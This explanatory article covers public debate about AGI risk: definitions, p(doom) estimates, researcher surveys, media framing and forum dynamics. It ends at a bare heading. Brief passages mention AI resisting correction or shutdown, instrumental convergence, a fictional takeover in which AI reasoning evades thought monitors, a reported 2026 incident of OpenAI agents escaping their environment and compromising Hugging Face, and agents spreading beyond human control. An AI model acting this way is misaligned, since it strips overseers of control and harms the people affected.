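# Public communication about AGI risk: researchers, online audiences and the debate over advanced AI

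## AGI risk as a subject of public debate

The public debate about AGI risk is about whether future artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and what companies, governments and voters should do about it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers and hobbyists began the debate on mailing lists and web forums in the early 2000s. It has since moved to newspapers, podcasts, social media, television and parliaments. Some of the most prominent warnings now come from people who build the technology.

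### The terms

Most speakers roughly agree on what AGI means but set the threshold in different places. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both.

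Among other definitions, Google DeepMind's grades systems on how well and how broadly they perform, while that of François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar skill. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the popular claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under the family based on task performance and failed under three others. There was too little data to judge it under the fifth, which is based on whether AI replaces workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the tally is only an illustration, but it explains why new evidence about a system so rarely ends an argument about whether that system is AGI.

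In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. No test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, depending on whether the software around the model kept its reasoning from one step to the next.

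Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Musser found in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that speakers conflate it with AGI, although a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were general but barely coherent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, says many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived and someone who fears that it would end human control may not disagree about any actual machine.

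The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he applied it to threats of premature extinction or of "the permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, matures into something irremediably flawed, or does well for a time and then ruins its prospects. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe.

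For AI, the main case short of extinction is loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines this as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording. A permanent loss of control can count as existential even if everyone survives, so a speaker who calls AI an existential risk is not necessarily predicting that everyone will die.

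The term p(doom), for "probability of doom", began as forum shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Prominent researchers' estimates range from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Comparing these estimates can mislead because many come without a date, a problem raised in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and because "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

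Even one person's risk estimate can vary with the question asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts him at about 50%. Both figures have a basis in what Hinton said in 2024, when he gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, arrived at 20% in 2023 partly by assuming a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. Someone who reasoned the same way but assumed that AI was certain to reach human level in that time would have given a higher number.

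Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and predicting an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the term can apply to a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, as well as to a program rewriting its own code. The operation qualifies if the gains from each round raise the capacity for the next.

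There is no agreement on how much human help the definition of recursive self-improvement allows. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an October 2026 workshop where a group of specialists had to list the conditions for letting the process begin, and soon found that they meant different things by it. Conitzer observes that if humans may still perform some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest, recursive self-improvement seems to be under way already. There is less evidence of an AI designing and building a much better successor on its own.

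### The case for worry and the case for doubt

People who worry about AGI point out that companies are trying to build systems that exceed people in general ability, while nobody has a dependable way to control such systems or check what goals they are pursuing. A capable system with the wrong goals might seek power and resist correction. Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to notice such problems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond as things that AI progress could outrun. Bostrom argues that humanity's long survival offers little reassurance, because it has no record of surviving threats of its own making. Loss of control could also be gradual. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) reviews newer scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over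 work, culture and government to AI bit by bit until they cannot take them back. Because the worst outcomes are permanent, those who worry argue that even a modest probability of them justifies strong precautions now.

Doubters dispute different links in that chain. Some think present systems are further from general intelligence than the companies imply. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research who does expect superhuman machines one day, told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Others accept that AI will improve quickly but doubt that the world would change as fast, since drug trials take years and elections are held on a schedule. Two Anthropic writers whom Conitzer quotes expect such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people. A third objection concerns the quality of the argument. Jedlička complains that the gradual scenarios depict a public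 that never fights back. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, along with machines described as if they had human minds. Their review covers papers collected in September 2024, and weak arguments for a risk do not show that the risk is small. The sceptics whom Roose (2023) described in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* thought the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat. That objection looks weaker now that Astra solves 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

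### Who takes part

Company researchers and executives know the most about unreleased systems and have the most money at stake. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, while their companies compete to build it. Academics such as Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell give the warnings scientific credibility, though their profession as a whole has been slower to speculate. Conitzer attributes this caution to the "AI winters", the slumps after which AI researchers had a reputation for overpromising. Campaigners work through nonprofits, chiefly the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

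Three groups with little in common oppose those who warn about AGI risk. Critics focused on present harms, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want attention on issues such as the market power of large technology firms and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Sceptics of AGI, of whom LeCun is the best known, doubt that current methods will lead to a dangerous machine. Advocates of faster development, often called accelerationists and prominently represented by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, see delay as the greater danger.

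These groups partly overlap. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI has arrived, co-wrote the definition with Hendrycks and others. Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a pause and runs an AI company. The first reference in that letter is a paper on present harms by Emily Bender, Gebru and others.

People who warn of catastrophe are often called "doomers", mostly by their opponents, though they sometimes use the word themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used it in 2023 when he complained to Roose of a misconception "that there only are a handful of doomers".

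### How the subject reached the public

Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". Those who continued found each other online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about recursive self-improvement by 2001. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2009 a commenter on the new forum LessWrong apparently coined the term p(doom).

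Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to general readers in 2014, and the same year Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". Most academics still avoided it. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, a stranger at Conitzer's table began by asking him when the intelligence explosion would happen. Conitzer found this an alarming way to start a conversation.

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, brought the warnings to a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. A single paragraph of the letter covers propaganda, job losses, loss of control and minds that might "replace us". The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but few came from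 the leading laboratories, and the laboratories did not pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by the day of release, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement to 22 words. Hendrycks told Roose that they wanted signatures from experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He said that a list of thirty proposals "dilutes the message". The organisers also wanted to create what they called common knowledge. Many researchers had voiced their fears only in private, and a public list of signatories let each of them see how many others felt the same. The LessWrong announcement,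 *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without losing respectability.

The statement is brief and contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so readers can infer little from a signature about what the signer expects to happen. Its brevity also made it easy to reword. Signers had endorsed a ranking of priorities, but the organisers headlined their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger. A person can accept the ranking and reject the headline, because a small chance of extinction may deserve as much effort as a larger chance of a disaster that humanity would survive.

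In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took the opposite approach with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states a position that people with only vague concerns would not share. In Conitzer's summary, its takeover story features an AI whose thoughts drift into something like a foreign language, so safeguards built to detect bad thoughts no longer work. The same year, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures. By September 2026, a single researcher's resignation from Anthropic could set off a worldwide argument.

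### Four ideas from communication research

Anyone who warns the public has a theory, stated or not, of why people are unconvinced. The most common is the deficit model, which assumes that people disagree because they lack facts and will change their minds once they have them. A doctor who answers a parent's doubts about a vaccine with another leaflet is relying on this model. Critics reply that the parent may have read the first leaflet and distrust the clinic, or may weigh the same facts differently. They argue that trust and values, as well as information, affect how people respond.

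Both sides of the AI debate lapse into deficit thinking, the assumption that people disagree with them because they lack knowledge. It is easy to read too much into the evidence for this assumption. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Their lack of knowledge could explain this, but it could also be that people who find a subject unconvincing seldom study it.

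Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. A council can present a bypass as relief for a congested high street or as the loss of a wood, and residents will argue about different things depending on which they heard first. Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war frames it as an issue of security and international cooperation, while a trade union that talks about AI in terms of lay-offs frames it as an issue for bargaining.

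Salience is how highly people rank an issue among the things they care about, as distinct from what they believe about it. Nearly everyone tells pollsters that rivers should be cleaner, but very few vote on that basis. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. That result measures belief but doesn't show whether those people would put AI ahead of rents or hospital waiting times.

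An elite cue is a signal from a trusted politician, expert or commentator that people use to form their own view. For example, a voter who has never read a trade treaty may oppose it because her party's leader does. This is often a sensible shortcut, since nobody can study everything. The 2023 statement worked this way, giving readers a long list of eminent names and almost no argument. Politicians picked it up quickly, and in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues recount. Cues can also conflict. Meta's leaders had not signed, and LeCun's absence was a cue for anyone who trusted his judgement.

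## What AI researchers think, and which of them the public hears

The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were eminent, but they were not chosen to represent their profession. Well over a hundred thousand people publish research on AI, and most of them never speak to a reporter. Surveys are the best available guide to what they think. In one recent survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, while in another, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Both results could be right despite the apparent contradiction, because the surveys asked different questions more than two years apart.

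### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London (UCL), analyses survey answers from 4,260 researchers. The team listed 165,226 people who had written at least one of 43,325 AI papers posted to a large online research repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

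The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the analysis uses responses from about 4%. Low rates are normal in email surveys of scientists, and the team accepts that people who like answering such questions are probably over-represented. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government, so the survey is much better evidence about academics than about the staff of OpenAI or DeepSeek. It was only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China.

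The survey asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it. The survey team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Hype came to 5.1% and existential risk to 3.4%, about the same as the use of AI where it isn't needed. Asked to weigh AI as a whole, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

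O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a public debate dominated by extreme promises and threats. The figure is good evidence that extinction is not what most researchers think of first, but weaker evidence about how many take the danger seriously, partly because the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories come to at most 10.4%, since one answer can fall into several of them, and that total would be about level with malicious use. Some of these people were surely worried about something milder than catastrophe. But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

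The categories also mix causes with outcomes. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen could fall under malicious use, however many deaths they had in mind. Other respondents in that category had very different concerns. One wrote that they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence at all, only about what armies and profit-hungry companies would do with much stupider machines.

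A bigger limitation is that researchers named a single worry and gave no probabilities. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still answer "misinformation", because she sees it every day and is nearly certain that it will get worse. The team deliberately avoided probabilities because they think such questions treat researchers as prophets and conceal their uncertainty. That choice is reasonable, but it means the survey cannot show that researchers consider extinction unlikely. It also cannot support the paper's advice that policymakers should work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks", because a count of top worries doesn't settle which risks should take priority.

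### A majority for slowing down

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread well beyond safety campaigners.

The same group of researchers could have produced both the new figure, which is about a policy of slowing down, and UCL's 3%, which is about a fear. Someone whose main worry is unemployment or disinformation has as good a reason to want a slowdown as someone who expects a machine takeover.

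UCL came closer in mid-2024, when it asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The difference between that four in ten and the more than half who favoured "slowing or stopping" isn't evidence of a trend, because the two questions differ. A person who thinks the present speed is about right would disagree with "as quickly as possible" but would also decline to slow down. UCL's statement also covered AI of every kind, including medical imaging and translation, which many people would gladly speed up while holding back frontier systems. "Slowing or stopping" also groups together people who may want very different things, from a few months of extra testing to a ban.

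The survey answers were also almost two years old when O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026. Respondents had not seen AI win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as it did in 2025, or heard company scientists talk about automating their own research. They also answered before a 2026 incident, described in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Events like these have probably changed some minds, but to find out how many, somebody would have to repeat UCL's questions with a similar sample.

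Survey results also depend on who is sampled. A list of people who published before March 2024 leaves out everyone who entered the field later, as well as company staff who never publish. Other sampling methods have different biases. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study of 272 AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community, who judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. They rated the catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety regulators normally tolerate, according to MIT Sloan, whose researchers ran the study with Queensland's. People who specialize in AI risk know more about it than most AI researchers do, but they are also more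 likely to have been worried before they started, since worry is a common reason for choosing the work. Their judgment is useful as specialist opinion, but it doesn't represent the views of AI researchers as a whole, and a finding about "more than half of researchers" is hard to interpret without knowing how they were chosen.

### One question, 5% and 16%

The most quoted survey of AI researchers is older than any of these. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They asked a random part of the sample for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the ...", and 1,321 people answered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

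The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, while the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the most pessimistic researcher answered 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. A gap like the one in the survey therefore means that most respondents gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones.

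Whether the median or the mean is better depends on what one wants to know. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean gives more weight to the alarmed minority. That makes sense if the minority might be right, but the mean also gives more weight to people who type 50% when they mean "no idea". Neither measures the danger, and Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

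A headline writer can get several accurate and very different stories out of the 2023 results:

| Accurate headline | What a reader would miss |
|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% | A sizeable minority gave much higher figures |
| AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average | At least half of them said 5% or less |
| Half of AI researchers see a risk of 5% or more | Half also see a risk of 5% or less, because many chose exactly 5% |
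| Two-thirds of AI researchers expect more good than bad from superhuman AI | Almost half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |

The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), attributes the view of half the survey's respondents to "researchers", which makes it sound like a joint finding by the field. It also omits the other outcomes the survey asked about, such as people surviving but permanently losing power.

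Critics of the survey have focused on its wording and on who agreed to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine able to beat people at every task. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on existential risk.

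AI Impacts can rebut the charge that a single odd question produced the result. Everyone who finished the survey was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four differently worded versions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth. This does less to answer Dietterich's complaint, because every version went only to people who had agreed to take part. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, and mostly found similar rates. But a check on things like career stage or country can't detect researchers who stayed away because they thought the premise was silly.

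The version that produced 10% asked only about catastrophe from humans being unable to control advanced AI. The general question covered that route and others, so its median should have been at least as high, but it was half as large. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific mechanism evidently made the danger easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's timelines. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave an even chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

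People still quote the 5% figure, largely because nothing has replaced it. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked forum readers for a newer survey with similar findings in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The figure reflects opinions from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

The 2023 survey and the UCL survey are easier to reconcile than might be expected from the argument between their organisers. More than half of the 2023 respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most AI researchers seem to think catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and to worry more about other things.

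### Why experts disagree

Researchers disagree about whether AGI is coming at all. In UCL's sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who didn't) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). They were also keener on developing AI as quickly as possible, so believing that AGI is coming doesn't place someone on one side of the debate.

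Researchers can also expect AGI while doubting that today's methods will produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026, and some of those members may answer differently today.

Other experts disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be. The 2025 survey of 111 experts, in which the least informed respondents were also the least concerned, found two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The clusters differed in how much importance they gave to safety research, although 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost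 any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. People who think of AI as a tool have little reason to look up that argument, and without it they have little reason to change their view. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the split is familiar. The UCL respondent who feared armies and companies more than rogue machines, for example, saw AI as a tool that people could misuse.

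A December 2025 analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, traced the disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts. It found much less disagreement over values, such as whether to care more about future generations or people alive now. A causal model is a view of how one thing leads to another, such as whether training a system to pursue goals would also make it resist being switched off. A forecast is a view of what will happen and when. If the two sides differ mainly on these, evidence could in principle narrow the gap, though much of the decisive evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The finding may not hold for the whole debate, because guests on a technology podcast have a good deal in common. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who objects on the grounds of whose suffering counts and who holds power, are arguing at least partly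 about values.

Talk of two sides can also obscure how many researchers are torn. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. About 21% were simply positive and fewer than 10% were sceptical. The UCL team thinks that the people closest to a technology tend to be the least certain about it, and interprets its own results as an example. Those results show a wide range of worries across researchers but not how sure each researcher was, and firm but conflicting opinions would have produced the same table.

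### Whom the news quotes

When the UCL team first released its findings in 2025, it complained that the range of views among researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", Tech Brew reported. Ordinary news judgement accounts for a lot of this. Reporters need something new, from a source whom readers will recognise or whose job title explains why they should listen. A typical UCL respondent wrote something close to "It's a powerful tool which can be misused", which an editor has little reason to run. In September 2026 Axios quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, on AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. Ball's job is strategy, so even a quotation from inside a leading laboratory may not come from someone who builds the models.

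Seniority also affects which researchers the public hears. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The first names on the list are John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their names made the statement news. They also know more than almost anyone about unreleased systems, so reporters have good reason to seek them out. But they have large financial stakes, and nobody can tell from the list what their colleagues think, because it doesn't show how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign. The request is also milder than it may sound, since someone could support developing the tools while hoping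 that nobody ever uses them.

Staff lower down have more to lose by speaking. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns in public. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

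By 2026 the chief scientists were signing too, which presumably made it safer for everyone else, but many signatories still held back. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Only 70, about one in sixteen, left a public comment that a journalist could quote, even though the signatories had already decided to take a public position.

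University researchers are freer to talk, but they seldom know what happens inside the companies. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI research moves into firms with commercial reasons for secrecy.

Researchers who want to do more than speak face a harder version of the same problem, because one who quits alone loses a job and changes very little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes a pledge to stop work that would take effect only once enough others had made it. The plan would begin with a survey of researchers and cover seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The post leaves open whether Chinese researchers would be less willing or less able to take part. Their views are also among the hardest to find in the surveys, and English-language news rarely quotes them.

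## How researchers and online communities talk to each other

Many AI researchers post online, and much of the public argument about AGI starts there. A claim may begin as a forum comment, turn into a one-line post on X and become a podcast host's question a month later. Readers on each site reward different things, and this affects which arguments spread from one site to another.

### Where the arguments happen

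The longest arguments are on specialist forums. LessWrong is the best known, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, carries more technical work. The EA Forum is for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Readers of these sites are younger than the general public. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* uses readers of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten as a stand-in for the LessWrong community and gives their average age as 37.6, compared with 50.0 in a survey of the US public.

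Some readers are also influential. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, says ideas from the site have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five big AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). It made that claim in a 2025 appeal for donations, so it had an incentive to overstate the site's influence. Lightcone also reported in the appeal that the number of visitors almost doubled that year.

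LessWrong users vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and on whether they agree with it, so a good objection to a popular view can still rise to the top. Corrections work better on forums than almost anywhere else, because the objection stays under the post and the author can change the text. But people who encounter the claim elsewhere may not see the correction. AI 2027, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years, came out in April 2025 on a website that Lightcone helped to build. By the end of the year it had more than 9 million views, two YouTube videos about it had roughly 9 million and 4 million, and hundreds of news stories had covered it. Lightcone concedes in an appeal that the scenario's timelines are too short, but few of the people who learned about AI 2027 on YouTube are likely to have read that.

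Reddit's audience is much larger and more mixed. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits (topic communities) in the six months after ChatGPT's release. A fifth of the comments came from r/singularity, which then had about 955,000 members. r/MachineLearning, where people in the field discuss papers, was not among the ten biggest sources, so the sample provides little evidence of how researchers use Reddit.

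A few frequent commenters can also look like a community. In r/aiwars, a forum for arguing about AI, 249 people wrote 1,227 of the comments, or about five each, compared with an average of 1.3 in r/technology. Votes determine what most visitors see, and an early joke can easily outrank a careful correction posted six hours later. Even if the correction becomes the top comment, people screenshot the post's title, which nobody can edit on Reddit.

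On X, researchers, reporters, investors and politicians can all see the same post, which makes it the quickest route into the news, but few posts spread widely. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) compared tweets by 30 "AI influencers" on a list drawn up by IBM with tweets by about 33,000 other people who used AI hashtags. Only 35% of the influencers' tweets got any retweets, against 63% of the others'. The influencers still averaged 40 retweets to the others' 19, because a few of the influencers' tweets spread very widely, including one with 31,297 retweets. The list mixed scientists with entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, so the results partly reflect fame, and X has changed how it ranks posts many times since. If a similar pattern still holds, the public mostly sees an expert's rare popular posts and very little of what the same expert usually writes.

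A correction on X is usually a new post, so it needs luck to spread widely, just as the original did. X also lets users attach notes to misleading posts, but notes work best for plain errors of fact, and arguments about AGI are more often about what will happen.

Newsletters give a writer thousands of words and a fairly stable readership. Writers who live on subscriptions have to keep those readers, so they benefit from a recognisable point of view as well as accuracy. They can correct a mistake on the website but not in the copies already emailed. Claims tend to spread beyond newsletters when other writers quote a paragraph, and those writers may drop the qualifications around it.

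A guest on a long podcast or video may have three hours and a friendly host, which is enough for a complete argument, but guests still leave a lot out. For *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.9 against 5.5), and about three-quarters of conclusions depended on at least one premise the guest never stated.

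Few of the unstated premises were factual. Guests stated more than 90% of their factual premises but left about four in ten of their value judgements and definitions unstated. Listeners who share the guest's background will probably fill these in correctly. Other people may not, and they are the most likely to encounter the argument as a two-minute clip. If the guest got something wrong, people who saw the clip may never hear a correction made in a later episode.

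### Context collapse and audience capture

Context collapse occurs when several audiences merge into one, so words meant for insiders reach people who lack the background. For example, a surgeon might joke with colleagues about a dull operation but would be mortified if the patient's family overheard.

Offline, people can explain their work differently to each group. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and found that explaining their work to other groups was one of their main difficulties. One woman told her family that she just sold data. A data scientist let his relatives think he was a software engineer, because several uncles did that work and they all knew what a laptop was. Neither could do this in a public post, because relatives and data scientists would read the same explanation.

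*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from the early months of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, describes how a warning about AI can fail when listeners don't hear the assumptions behind it. According to the post, Yudkowsky may be rational to say, under certain assumptions, that humanity is doomed with 99% certainty, but a stranger won't wait for him to list them and will "move on with their busy day, and assume he's crazy". The example is believable, but it is the writer's guess, and the post has no data on how strangers reacted.

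Audience capture is the gradual drift of a speaker's message towards what their followers reward. For example, a comedian whose political jokes get the biggest laughs may be telling only political jokes a year later. Audience capture changes what the speaker says even if every follower understands them perfectly, whereas context collapse can happen to a single sentence without its author changing their mind.

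The two also call for different evidence. To establish context collapse, a researcher has to show that missing background led outsiders to take a post to mean something its intended readers didn't. Evidence that outsiders disliked the post isn't enough. A researcher could test this by showing some outsiders the post alone and others the post with the discussion around it. If both groups read it the same way, the lack of context wasn't the problem.

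Audience capture is harder to show. It would take a dated record of what someone said and how followers responded, showing that the speaker's message shifted toward what followers had already praised. Even then, the speaker may have learned something new, since anyone who grew more worried about AI between 2022 and 2026 had plenty of new evidence to point to. The followers may also have gathered around someone who already held the view. Knowing what the speaker says in private would help, because a captured speaker should sound different when no followers are listening.

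By this standard, audience capture in the AGI debate is still mostly an accusation. It is easy to make against anyone with a large following, and none of the studies described here compares changes in a prominent speaker's message with the audience's response. Context collapse has better support, because audiences report being confused, but it is also easy to overdiagnose. For example, the resignation from Anthropic that caused a stir in September 2026 could be mistaken for a message meant only for insiders. The researcher had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, so he evidently wanted outsiders to read it, even if he didn't expect so many.

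### A long argument on a forum

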